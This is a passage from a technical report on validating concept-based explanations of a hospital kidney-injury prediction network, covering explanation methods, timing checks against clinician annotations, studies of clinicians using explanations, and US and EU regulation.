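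If a hospital wants to explain one particular network, a reversal in another copy does not make the explanation wrong, but it does mean that the finding may not hold after the next update and that nobody should present it as a fact about the disease or about networks of this type. The comparison between copies has to use scores for the same patients rather than the directions themselves, because activation number 12 in one copy has no particular relation to activation number 12 in another.

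### Crediting the right concept

Retraining can't reveal a false association that appears in every version of the network, such as an "infection" direction that looks important only because the networks respond to severe illness.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, deal with this by analysing many concepts together. Their method divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts and the outcome:

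1. Label every example for all the available concepts and for the outcome, and put all the labels and activations on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted mix of labels and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract both mixes, then look for another pair in what remains. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between labels and activations.
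3. Within each pair, rank the labels by their weight. Credit the top label with all the variation it explains in the activation mix, the next with only what it adds, and so on.
4. Add up each label's credit and divide by the layer's total variance. Whatever is left over is the unexplained share.

Suppose severity explains 80% of the variance in a layer's only activation. Infection has no effect of its own, but its correlation with severity is 0.6. Tested alone, infection appears to explain 0.6² × 80%, or 29%, of the variance. ICON ranks severity first and attributes 80% of the variance to it. Infection then adds nothing, and the remaining 20% is unexplained.

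Rane and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions by adding an artefact, the dark rim of a microscope lens. They trained one network only on images without the rim, so it could not have learned to use the rim as a sign of melanoma. They analysed this network with sets of images in which the rim was correlated with melanoma to varying degrees. ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the rim for every set. A linear classifier attributed up to 12% to it, and this share rose with the correlation in the test images. The scores from concept directions were also high, whether the direction came from a classifier or a difference of means.

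So a direction can make a concept look important because of the patients an analyst used to examine the network, even if the network never learned the concept. The comparison is slightly unfair to TCAV because Rane and colleagues converted its scores to shares of a total and, in this experiment, skipped its usual significance tests, which might have removed some of the false findings.

ICON also showed the difference between a concept that a network encodes and one that it uses. The rim was present in the early layers of the clean network, since it was in the images, but had almost disappeared by the last layers. In networks trained on images where the rim did indicate melanoma, it persisted to the last layers and accounted for up to 43% of the importance assigned to all the concepts and diagnoses. In simulated images with known answers, ICON was more accurate than seven other methods in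 the two inner layers, though far from perfect. Its errors there were 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives.

All of these tests used images, including brain scans, rather than time series. Coarse labels could be a particular problem for ICON because it assigns shared variation to the strongest label. Suppose true infection explains 80% of an activation's variance and severity has no effect of its own. The analyst has only a whole-stay infection label, which has a correlation of 0.5 with true hourly infection, while severity's correlation with true hourly infection is 0.6. If the errors in the label are unrelated to severity, ICON attributes 29% of the variance to severity and 9% to infection, and leaves 62% unexplained. Infection looks minor because its label is worse. The large unexplained share suggests that something is missing but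 doesn't identify it, and it can also come from concepts that the network encodes in a non-linear way.

### Classifier weights or patterns

The method for computing the direction can also change the result. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, distinguish the weights of a classifier, which they call a filter, from a pattern. A filter is the best combination of activations for detecting the concept. A pattern describes how the activations change when the concept is present:

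pattern = covariance of the activations with the label / variance of the label.

For yes-or-no labels, the pattern points in the same direction as the difference of means.

The two can diverge even when the labels are perfect and the groups differ only in the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations. Infection raises the first by 2 and doesn't affect the second. Dehydration is equally common in both groups and changes both activations by the same amount, which has a variance of 1. Each activation also has independent noise with a variance of 1.

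| | Pattern | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0.89, −0.45) |
| Angle from the true infection direction | 0° | 27° |
| AUROC for detecting infection | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Influence score if the prediction depends only on the second activation | 0 | −0.45 |

Subtracting the second activation makes the filter a better detector because it removes some of the dehydration signal from the first. But if the AKI prediction depends only on the second activation, the filter's influence score is negative, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that infection lowers the predicted risk, when it actually has no influence on it.

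Pahde and colleagues found the same trade-off in image networks. They added timestamps to some pictures and brightened others, then measured the true direction by comparing each picture with and without the change. Patterns were closer to this direction in every layer they tested, but filters better separated the changed pictures from the unchanged ones. In another test, they built a set of artificial birds in which each species had one defining part, so the network had to use that part. The TCAV scores showed the strongest possible influence in all three network designs with patterns, but in only one with filters. Pahde and colleagues suggest that filters may still be the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present.

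An analyst could therefore use a filter for the presence score and a pattern for the influence score. The influence score is also worth computing with both the filter and the pattern. If the two results have different signs, neither is safe to report until the analyst finds out why.

Yang and Mahony (2026), in *TPCAV*, found such a sign error by testing a case with a known answer. Their network predicted where the protein CTCF binds to DNA, and they built the concept group by inserting CTCF's known binding sequence into random stretches of the human genome. TCAV wrongly gave the sequence a negative influence on predicted binding. Several activations responded to the sequence, some raising the prediction and some lowering it, and the classifier had relied on the wrong ones. Converting the activations into uncorrelated components first gave the correct sign for this protein and all the others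 they tested. In a hospital model, the AKI concept can serve as the test with a known answer. A method that gives it a negative influence on predicted AKI should not be used for infection.

Using patterns does not prevent confounding. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that a pattern mixes the concept with anything that accompanies it, including the real causes of the outcome, unless all the examples have the same outcome. Jennah and colleagues met this condition by using only windows without atrial fibrillation. The 24-hour windows for NSAIDs and antibiotics also meet it, since every patient in both groups is about to develop AKI. The AKI concept cannot meet it. Even when all the examples have the same outcome, the groups can differ in other ways.

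### Changing the concept itself

None of these checks changes the network's training data or its inputs. Rane and colleagues advise following up ICON's findings with more targeted tests. They had trained a network to recognize binge drinkers from brain scans, with 60.0% accuracy where chance was 50%, and ICON attributed the network's final layer mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of the original network's above-chance accuracy therefore probably came from brain differences related to sex rather than drinking.

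Retraining of this kind shows what a design learns from the data, but it produces a different network. To test an existing network, the analyst has to change the concept in the input. Bjøru and colleagues do this for photographs of faces. They calculate how likely it is that changing a concept would be enough to change the network's prediction, which they call the probability of sufficiency. This requires a causal model of how the concepts affect each other and a second network that redraws the photograph with the new concepts.

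In one example, a network classified a man and a woman as young. Adding glasses changed neither classification. Giving them grey hair made the network classify the man as old but not the woman. Altered pictures are much easier to interpret than a slope in activation space, because anyone can look at them and judge whether they show the intended change.

However, the answer depends on the causal model. For another photograph, the probability that making the person old would change the classification was 0.121 with a fully specified model, between 0.121 and 0.138 with weaker assumptions, and 0 if the concepts had no effect on each other. The last result was lower because that version leaves out the fact that older people are more likely to have grey hair and glasses.

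Infection would be far harder to add to a hospital record. It affects temperature, heart rate and white cell count over many hours, and staff respond with tests, fluids and antibiotics, each of which changes later entries. A generator would need to reproduce all of these effects, including changes in how often staff take measurements. Otherwise the network might respond to unrealistic patterns in the record instead of to infection.

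Smaller interventions are practical now and can rule out specific explanations. For the antibiotics direction, the analyst can delete only the antibiotic entries from a patient's record and run the network again. If the presence score falls sharply, the direction mostly detects the drug entry. The analyst can also add an antibiotic entry to the records of patients with no sign of infection and check whether the score rises sharply. If neither test changes the score much, the direction must depend on something else in the record, which could be infection or severe illness. To distinguish these, the analyst can replace the temperatures and white cell counts with normal values, and in a separate run replace signs of severity that are not specific to infection, such as low blood pressure. The score for an infection direction should change more in the first run than in the second.

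## Checking the timing against cases where it is known

An "infection" direction may respond to temperature and white cell count as it should but still get the timing wrong. The presence score could rise a day late, or stay high for two days after the patient has recovered. To check this, an analyst needs to know at which hours the patient had an infection, which most hospital records do not show. The analyst can test the same procedure on a different concept whose timing is known, or ask clinicians to mark when infection was present in a sample of stays.

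### Hiding labels that a rule can recover

If a rule can calculate a concept, we know when that concept was present in real records. Real records are a harder test than the synthetic series that Mincu and colleagues built.

Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a suitable task from MIMIC-III. They used mean arterial pressure, temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and oxygen saturation at 2,252 time points, and set a threshold on each vital sign to define a yes-or-no concept. The outcome was positive if the patient had breached at least two thresholds. Their method received the vital signs and the outcome, but not the five concepts it was meant to recover.

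They generated many candidate concepts, discarded the sets that predicted the outcome poorly, and kept 20 candidates that differed from each other. A true concept counted as found if one of the 20 matched it with an F1 score of at least 0.9. F1 is high only if a candidate flags most of the true cases and little else. They tried six ways of choosing the 20, and each found four of the five concepts but missed blood pressure, which could be detected only because the true concepts were known.

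This task doesn't test timing, because it treats each time point separately, but an analyst can adapt it:

1. Choose a concept that a rule can calculate every hour, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, and put the hourly labels aside.
2. Form a concept group of patients with at least one such hour and a control group of patients with none.
3. Learn a direction from the kind of label available for infection, for example one label per stay.
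4. Compute the presence score at every hour for patients who played no part in the training.
5. Bring back the hourly labels and compare them with the scores.

Step 3 is worth repeating with the true hourly labels. If the resulting direction accurately identifies when blood pressure was low, but the one from coarse labels does not, the coarse labels are causing the error. If both directions are inaccurate, the layer may not represent the concept in a way that a single direction can capture.

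The test concept should last about as long as the real one. Low blood pressure may last an hour or two and an infection several days, so a whole-stay label is wrong for a much larger share of hours when the concept is low blood pressure. A low platelet count may be a closer match to infection because it often persists for days.

The analyst can also plant a concept, for example by raising the temperature, heart rate and breathing rate in some patients' records for 48 hours from a random starting point. If the analyst chooses the patients at random, the concept group will not differ systematically from the controls beforehand, which makes the task fairly easy. Planting the pattern mainly in older patients makes it harder, and the analyst can see how large the age difference has to be before the method gets the timing wrong. A failure with a planted concept is harder to interpret, because the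 network may never have learned to represent it.

Success on these concepts doesn't show that the method can identify when infection or drug toxicity was present. Low blood pressure is defined by a threshold on one number that staff record often, whereas infection involves many measurements, develops gradually, and soon leads to treatment that changes the record. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot identify when blood pressure was low from whole-stay labels is unlikely to do better with infection.

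### Dating the concept in a sample of stays

For the real concept, the analyst can draw a random sample of stays from both groups and ask two clinicians to review each stay independently. The clinicians mark the first and last hour of the infection, or write that they can't tell. They should not see the predicted risk or the presence score, since either could influence their answers. They may use test results that arrived days later, so the score could lag behind the onset they mark because the network did not have those results yet.

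*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* (2025) uses a simple rule to date sepsis onset in its training data and a more laborious review of patient records in its test data. The rule put onset at the first two-point rise in the SOFA score, for 1,308 sepsis stays. The test data had 121 patients whose sepsis an expert physician had confirmed, and a complete review of their records gave the date and time of their first signs.

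Experts can also date a concept while the patient is still in hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), a specialist unit reviewed possible sepsis cases within hours of detection, and each label is dated to the time of that review. This date reliably records when experts confirmed sepsis, but the illness must have begun earlier.

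In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) had senior doctors in a German intensive care unit assess every patient at 2 pm each day, collecting 7,291 questionnaires in about a year. To measure agreement, pairs of doctors rated 126 patients. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.94 on whether a patient had sepsis, but it was only slight on whether the doctors suspected an infection. An "infection" concept might therefore have to be narrowed to something doctors judge more consistently.

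The 0.94 may also be too optimistic for other hospitals. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (2016) surveyed intensive care doctors using written cases and found poor agreement, even among those who felt confident with the definitions. The German doctors worked in one unit and knew the patients, and several said their daily survey had made them discuss cases more regularly. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that studying a single unit may overstate agreement, and that daily ratings are too infrequent to capture rapid changes.

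### How far experts and definitions disagree about onset

Clinicians can agree that a patient has sepsis but disagree about when it began. *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018) studied 80 cases at three American hospitals. At each hospital, the official reviewer and two clinicians independently looked for "time zero". A national quality measure defines this as the point when the record first shows suspected infection, signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

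The three reviewers' sepsis onset times matched to the minute in 36% of cases, fell within one hour of each other in 59%, and within three hours in 67.5%. When they disagreed, the typical gap between a clinician and the official reviewer was 40 minutes, but the largest was 11.6 days. Exact agreement was 45% when sepsis began in the emergency department or on the day of admission, but 16% when it began later, which is when dating the onset matters most for a patient-monitoring model.

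When a rule replaces the reviewer, the onset times and the patients included still depend on how the rule defines onset. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three readings of the Sepsis-3 definition in MIMIC-III, which put onset at the time of organ failure, the time when staff first suspected infection, or the earlier of the two. Depending on the reading, 867 to 2,178 admissions qualified, and the AUROC of their best model ranged from 0.829 to 0.869. About half of the spread in AUROC disappeared when they applied the same strict exclusions to all three.

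Lindner and colleagues compared such rules with their doctors' judgments. They counted a rule's onset as timely if it fell within the 24 hours before the first sepsis rating. Even with this wide window, the rules detected only about 55% of sepsis cases in time, and 29 to 38% of those that began in intensive care.

AKI has a more precise definition, but its onset depends on which part of the definition an analyst uses. Koeze, Keus and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence, timing and outcome of AKI in critically ill patients*, studied 1,376 patients. Among those who developed AKI after admission, falling urine output revealed it after a median of 13 hours and rising creatinine after 24. Staff tested creatinine only once a day, which explains part of the gap. A review of 50 studies, Malbrain, Tantakoun and colleagues (2024), *Urine output is an early and strong predictor of acute kidney injury*,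 reports that urine criteria gave a diagnosis 2.4 to 46 hours earlier. (One of its authors works for Becton Dickinson, a medical device company.)

Low urine output and raised creatinine do not always occur in the same patients. In *Algorithm-based detection of acute kidney injury according to full KDIGO criteria* (2023), a study of heart surgery patients, low urine output was the first sign of AKI in 11,665 patients, but only 3,950 of them later met the creatinine criterion. The urine criterion is also ambiguous. *Definition of hourly urine output influences reported incidence and staging* (2020) compares two readings of it in heart surgery patients. By urine or creatinine, 39.8% of them had AKI if output had to be low in every consecutive hour, and 72.9% did if only the average had to be low.

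A presence score that rises 11 hours before the creatinine criterion is met may be early, or it may be right by the urine criterion. The analyst should choose one definition of onset before comparing times. Disagreement between clinicians also limits how well any score can do. If a second clinician places the onset within six hours of the first clinician's time in 80% of stays, it makes little sense to require the presence score to come that close to the first clinician's time in 95%.

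### Measures that test timing

An AUROC pooled across patients can be high even when the score contains no information about timing. Suppose 50 infected patients and 50 controls each stay for 80 hours, and each infected patient has the infection for 24 of those hours. Suppose also that the score depends only on age, apart from random variation within each patient, and is higher in every infected patient than in any control.

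There are 1,200 hours with infection and 6,800 without. Of the hours without infection, 4,000 (59%) come from controls, and the score ranks every infected hour above them. The other 2,800 (41%) come from the infected patients themselves, and there the ranking is a coin flip. The pooled AUROC is

0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.79.

With 150 controls instead of 50, the AUROC rises to 0.91, although the score is no better for identifying when anyone was infected. Comparing hours only within the same patient gives an AUROC of 0.5 with either number of controls. Cohen and colleagues average their AUROC over all patients and times, as is usual for risk scores, but an AUROC averaged this way can't support a claim about timing.

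A score that merely rises over time can get a perfect within-patient AUROC. If an infection lasts from hour 56 to the end of the stay, a simple count of hours since admission ranks every infected hour above every earlier one and gets an AUROC of 1. The analyst should therefore report the result for the hour count as well. Stays in which the infection ends before discharge are especially useful, because a steadily rising score wrongly ranks the hours after the infection above the infected hours.

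| Measure | Calculation | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Within-patient AUROC | Chance that an hour with the concept scores above an hour without it in the same stay, averaged over patients | A score that simply rises during the stay |
| Onset error | Hour when the score first stays above a cutoff, minus the clinicians' onset | Leaving out stays in which the score never reaches the cutoff |
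| Overlap | Hours in both the flagged and the true interval, divided by hours in either | Flagging the whole stay when the concept lasts for most of it |
| False presence | Share of control stays in which the score reaches the cutoff | Comparing long stays with short ones |

The cutoff has to come from other patients. Suppose the clinicians mark an infection from hour 30 to hour 60, and the score is above the cutoff from hour 36 to hour 72. The onset error is six hours. The intervals share 24 hours and together cover 42, so the overlap is 24/42, or 0.57.

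*WS-IMUBench* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also measures the different ways an interval can be wrong. Missing the first six hours of an episode is "underfill", and running 12 hours too long is "overfill". A missed episode is a "deletion" and a false one an "insertion". These distinctions would help with hospital models because the likely causes differ. Overfill could come from the network's memory of an infection that has ended, while the change score is prone to underfill during a long, steady illness.

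### Recovering timing from coarse labels in motion data

*WS-IMUBench* is a benchmark for finding when people perform actions, such as walking or opening a door, in recordings from wearable motion sensors. Li, Yin and colleagues tested seven methods, most of them forms of multiple-instance learning, that trained on clips labelled with the actions they contained but not the times. For comparison, three other methods trained on exact start and end times.

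The score is mean average precision, from 0 to 100. A predicted interval counts as correct only if it has the right action and overlaps enough with the true interval, and the score averages the results over required overlaps from 0.3 to 0.7. The table gives the best method of each kind on whole recordings from people not in the training data.

| Dataset | Median length of an action | Best with coarse labels | Best with exact times |
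|---|---|---|---|
| RWHAR | 621 seconds | 65 | 71 |
| WEAR | 43 seconds | 63 | 75 |
| SBHAR | 13 seconds | 37 | 95 |
| WetLab | 11 seconds | 16 | 37 |
| XRFV2 | 7 seconds | 27 | 84 |
| Opportunity | 2.6 seconds | 11 | 51 |
| Hang-Time | 1.8 seconds | 27 | 29 |

Coarse labels worked almost as well as exact times for the longest actions but much worse for most of the short ones. Li, Yin and colleagues attribute this to the length of the actions and the number of sensor channels, but neither factor fully explains the results. The Opportunity dataset has by far the most channels and one of the worst results, while exact times hardly helped in Hang-Time, which has the shortest actions.

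Scores also varied widely among the seven methods, from 0.9 to 37 on SBHAR, and no method was best on every dataset. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that did well elsewhere will get the timing right.

On XRFV2, one method also did worse on new people. With 30-second windows, it scored 68 when the training data included the people it was tested on and 42 when it did not. The paper contrasts the 68 with a score of 17, but the 17 comes from processing whole recordings at once. Annotated stays should likewise come from patients who were not used to learn the direction.

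These results give some reason for optimism about timing infections that last for days, but timing is probably harder to recover from hospital data. Illnesses usually begin more gradually than actions, and a label for a nine-day stay narrows down the timing less than a label for a short clip. The same volunteers also tend to perform many of the actions, so a method gains little by recognizing the person. Infected patients may differ from controls throughout their stays, so a method could identify them without detecting when the infection is present.

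### Sixty annotated stays

Suppose two clinicians agree on an onset time for 60 patients whose infections began after admission, and the presence score places the onset within six hours of theirs in 42. That is 70%. With only 60 stays, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p from n independent cases, the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

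For p = 0.7 and n = 60, this gives about 57 to 80%. If 240 stays were annotated and the success rate were the same, the range would narrow to 64 to 75%. The formula assumes one stay per patient.

Whether 70% is good depends on how well a simpler method would do. Including infections already present on admission could make the result almost meaningless. In Lindner and colleagues' unit, 205 of the 314 sepsis cases they could classify were present on admission. With the same mix, always guessing "on admission" would be right in about 39 of 60 stays. Another useful comparison is the time of the first antibiotic order. If it falls within six hours of onset in 45 of the 60 stays, the presence score adds little for dating infections that staff have already treated.

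The score's timing can also be compared with a clinician's. Suppose a third clinician, working separately, is within six hours in 48 stays. The score is also within six hours in 36 of those stays but not in the other 12, and it is within six hours in six stays where the clinician is not. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to six would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The sample is therefore too small to show whether the clinician is better or the two are equally good.

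If the score clearly beats the simple methods and rarely flags controls, a result of 57 to 80% supports showing clinicians an approximate period in a supervised study, such as "signs of infection from roughly hours 42 to 54". But in 18 of the 60 stays, the score missed the onset by more than six hours or found none, so the result does not support showing an exact onset or using the score to decide when treatment should have started.

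### Repeating the check at a second hospital

At the second hospital, the analyst should start with the same network, direction, cutoff and six-hour allowance. If the analyst adjusts any of them to local data first, the test no longer shows whether the original explanation transfers. Local clinicians then date the concept in a new random sample that includes controls.

A worse result could come from how the clinicians date the concept instead of from the score. In the study by Rhee and colleagues, all three reviewers agreed exactly in 52% of cases at one hospital and 20% at another. Clinicians from both hospitals should therefore date the concept in some of the same stays from each site, so the analyst can check whether they apply it the same way.

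Suppose the score is within six hours in 30 of 60 stays at the second hospital, down from 42 of 60 at the first. The drop is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 37, so the timing is probably worse there, though how much worse is unclear. The hidden-label test on low blood pressure takes little work to repeat and can help locate the cause. If the score for low blood pressure also gets the timing wrong, the network may be handling the new hospital's data badly. If its timing is still right, the problem is more likely to lie in the infection direction or in how the hospital tests for and treats infections. The analyst can then learn a new direction from local patients, but must test it on a new set of annotated stays.

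## Testing the explanation with clinicians and deciding on its use

An explanation that gets the timing right at two hospitals could still lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, or make no difference to anyone. How much evidence it needs depends mainly on whether it will affect what staff do to patients or tell them.

### Developers, clinicians and patients

| Use | What a wrong explanation could do | Evidence needed first |
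|---|---|---|
| Developers look for faults in the model | Waste their time, or hide a real fault | The statistical checks on the direction |
| Clinicians read an alert | Lead to the wrong treatment | The timing checks as well, and a test in which clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than without it |
| Patients receive reasons | Lead someone to accept or refuse care on false grounds | All of the above, and clinical evidence that doesn't come from the model |

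Developers can use a fairly rough explanation because they can test whatever it suggests. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (2025) recommends comparing the main contributors to a model's correct and incorrect predictions, and concept scores would suit this well. Suppose the "infection" presence score is above its chance band in 70% of false alarms and 40% of true ones (invented figures). The network may be overreacting to antibiotics that surgeons give as a precaution, which the developers can test by deleting those entries and running the network again. The checklist warns that correct and incorrect predictions may share the same main contributors, so a gap like this is only a starting point for investigation.

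A clinician responding to an alert about one patient may have only a few minutes. If the display leads the clinician to continue or stop vancomycin, it affects the patient's care, even if the vendor describes it as background information.

Giving reasons to patients is harder still. A patient who hears "the computer expects kidney damage because you have an infection" will probably conclude that he has an infection, that the model relied on it, and that it is harming his kidneys. The influence score is evidence only about whether the model relied on it, and only for a small change in the model's activations. The patient has no practical way to check any of this. The doctor can usually give better reasons from the record, such as rising creatinine or a drug known to harm the kidneys, and so has little reason to mention concept scores unless the patient asks how the alert works.

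### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians when a model is biased. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and the other 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one.

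Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. With the biased model's predictions, it was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain also includes the effect of the predictions, so it can't be attributed entirely to the explanations.

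According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's explanations revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore show a model's mistake without helping the person who reads it.

It is hard to know whether named concepts would do better. These explanations marked regions of an image, and the word "age" on a display is harder to overlook than a highlighted patch of bone. But a doctor who would dismiss bone density as a reason to diagnose pneumonia might accept "infection" without questioning it.

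Other studies suggest that explanations add little to the benefit of the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction. Over 875 readings, the prediction added about 45 correct answers and the map about seven more, a gain that was not statistically significant. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so the extra seven could be due to seeing the scan a third time.

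The same review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of its total, as having a low risk of bias. One of those studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust. But such a survey can't show whether the maps improved decisions, and the clinicians' ratings of discovered concepts have the same limitation.

Studies that include only correct AI advice can't show whether an explanation makes people too trusting, because a display that persuades people to agree with everything would look like a success. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges this limitation, having used only cases in which the AI was right to keep the study short.

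*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a more demanding test. Clinicians chose an insulin dose for ten cases without help, then again after seeing the AI's dose, and a third time after seeing a faulty explanation. The researchers made the faulty explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features, without telling the clinicians. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. The errors are therefore clear-cut, but probably also easier to notice than a real system's mistakes.

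These studies used images, written cases and simulated decisions. None tested a concept direction or involved clinicians responding to hourly alerts about real patients. Clinicians on a ward can examine the patient and ask colleagues, which might protect them from a bad explanation. But they also get interrupted and see many alerts, which might make a bad explanation more likely to mislead them.

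### Whether clinicians need explanations at all

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient. They recommended validating the model thoroughly instead. An explanation comes from a second procedure that can itself fail, and a clinician looking at one explanation usually can't tell whether that procedure has failed. Validation at least measures how often the model is right. Doctors already prescribe some drugs on a similar basis, because trials have shown that the drugs help even though nobody fully understands how they work.

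*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) offers some support for this view, concluding that successful deployment depends more on experts' evaluation of clinical performance, and on users' initial attitudes and biases, than on explanation interfaces. However, the study used artificial cases, and some participants may have rushed through the questionnaire.

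In 2019, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues instead argued that clinicians need reasons they can act on, after asking clinicians in intensive and emergency care what they wanted from these models. A doctor cannot decide from a validated AKI risk of 45% alone whether to treat an infection, stop a drug or give fluids. Validation results are also averages, which may not apply to the patient in question. At a second Korean hospital, Lee and colleagues' 48-hour model was, at its worst time point, no better than guessing, so its overall performance would be a poor guide to the reliability of some of its alerts.

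The validation side replies that a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has an infection should look for one. A concept score is mostly evidence about the network, so a blood culture is better evidence about the patient. Even if a computer estimate would help, a model trained specifically to detect infection would probably do better than a direction taken from an AKI model. This seems right, and it removes much of the case for using concept scores at the bedside. Concept scores can hint at when to distrust the AKI alert, which an infection model can't do, but explanations failed at that task in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

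But explanations can help find errors that validation misses. If the test records contain the same false association as the training records, a model that relies on it will score well on both. A developer who finds that the model responds to antibiotic entries may catch the problem before the hospital changes its prescribing and the alerts stop working. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is mainly about single decisions, so it doesn't rule out using explanations this way.

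The disagreement over explanations at the bedside is partly about things a hospital can measure. It can test whether an explanation such as "signs of infection since about hour 48" is correct, and whether clinicians make better or worse decisions after reading it. A hospital that tests both doesn't have to decide in advance whether explanations are valuable in general. The hospital should still validate the model first, because a good explanation can't make up for a bad alert.

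### The rules in the United States

The current US position is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. US law excludes software for clinicians from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

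An hourly AKI alert would almost certainly count as a device. In one FDA example, software that analyzes hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration and alert a clinician fails all four criteria. Software that interprets repeated troponin tests over 24 hours also fails the first criterion, because the FDA treats the series as a pattern. Repeated creatinine tests are a close parallel.

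The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, even with a better explanation, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Faruq and Deoras explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth.

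Explanations matter more for software that supports slower decisions. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion partly because it gives clinicians no information about the key variables behind its recommendation. The FDA also recommends that software use plain language, note any missing or unexpected data, and provide information that clinicians can understand on their own. A presence score of 0.45 probably doesn't meet that last recommendation, since few clinicians could say what a cosine in activation space means.

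The guidance does not require developers to show that the displayed variables are the ones the model relied on. It is also nonbinding, and the FDA's other policies continue to apply to software that is a device. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so more guidance may be coming.

### The rules in the European Union

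The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, but they do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
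| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An AKI alert would normally fall under the later date if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the Omnibus removed machinery from the high-risk regime but kept medical devices in it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that AI which only assists users will not automatically be high-risk as a safety component, provided its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A missed kidney injury clearly poses such a risk.

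The AI Act's rules for medical devices could still change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the Act. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B, making compliance easier for manufacturers.

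Three articles of the Act are relevant to explanations. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for hospitals and other users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, so the article does not require an explanation for every prediction.

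The human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page require that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or override it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat this as an attempt to de-bias human oversight. Awareness alone may not achieve much, given that many clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were shown evidence of the model's bias.

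The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes the right of people affected by certain decisions to ask for an explanation of the decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it. The right covers systems listed in Annex III, so it would not apply to an AKI alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It might apply to a triage system, and the Commission gives the example of software that prioritizes emergency patients without making a clinical assessment. Even then, a hospital could arguably describe the system's role in a decision without explaining anything about the network's activations.

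None of these three articles explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful to the model, and neither does the FDA's guidance. Article 13 probably comes closest, because it requires instructions to contain correct information. A regulator could argue that instructions are incorrect if they present a display as the reason for an alert when it isn't, but that is one possible reading, and the article sets no test for it. A hospital that wants faithful explanations therefore has to demand evidence of faithfulness itself.

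### Silent running

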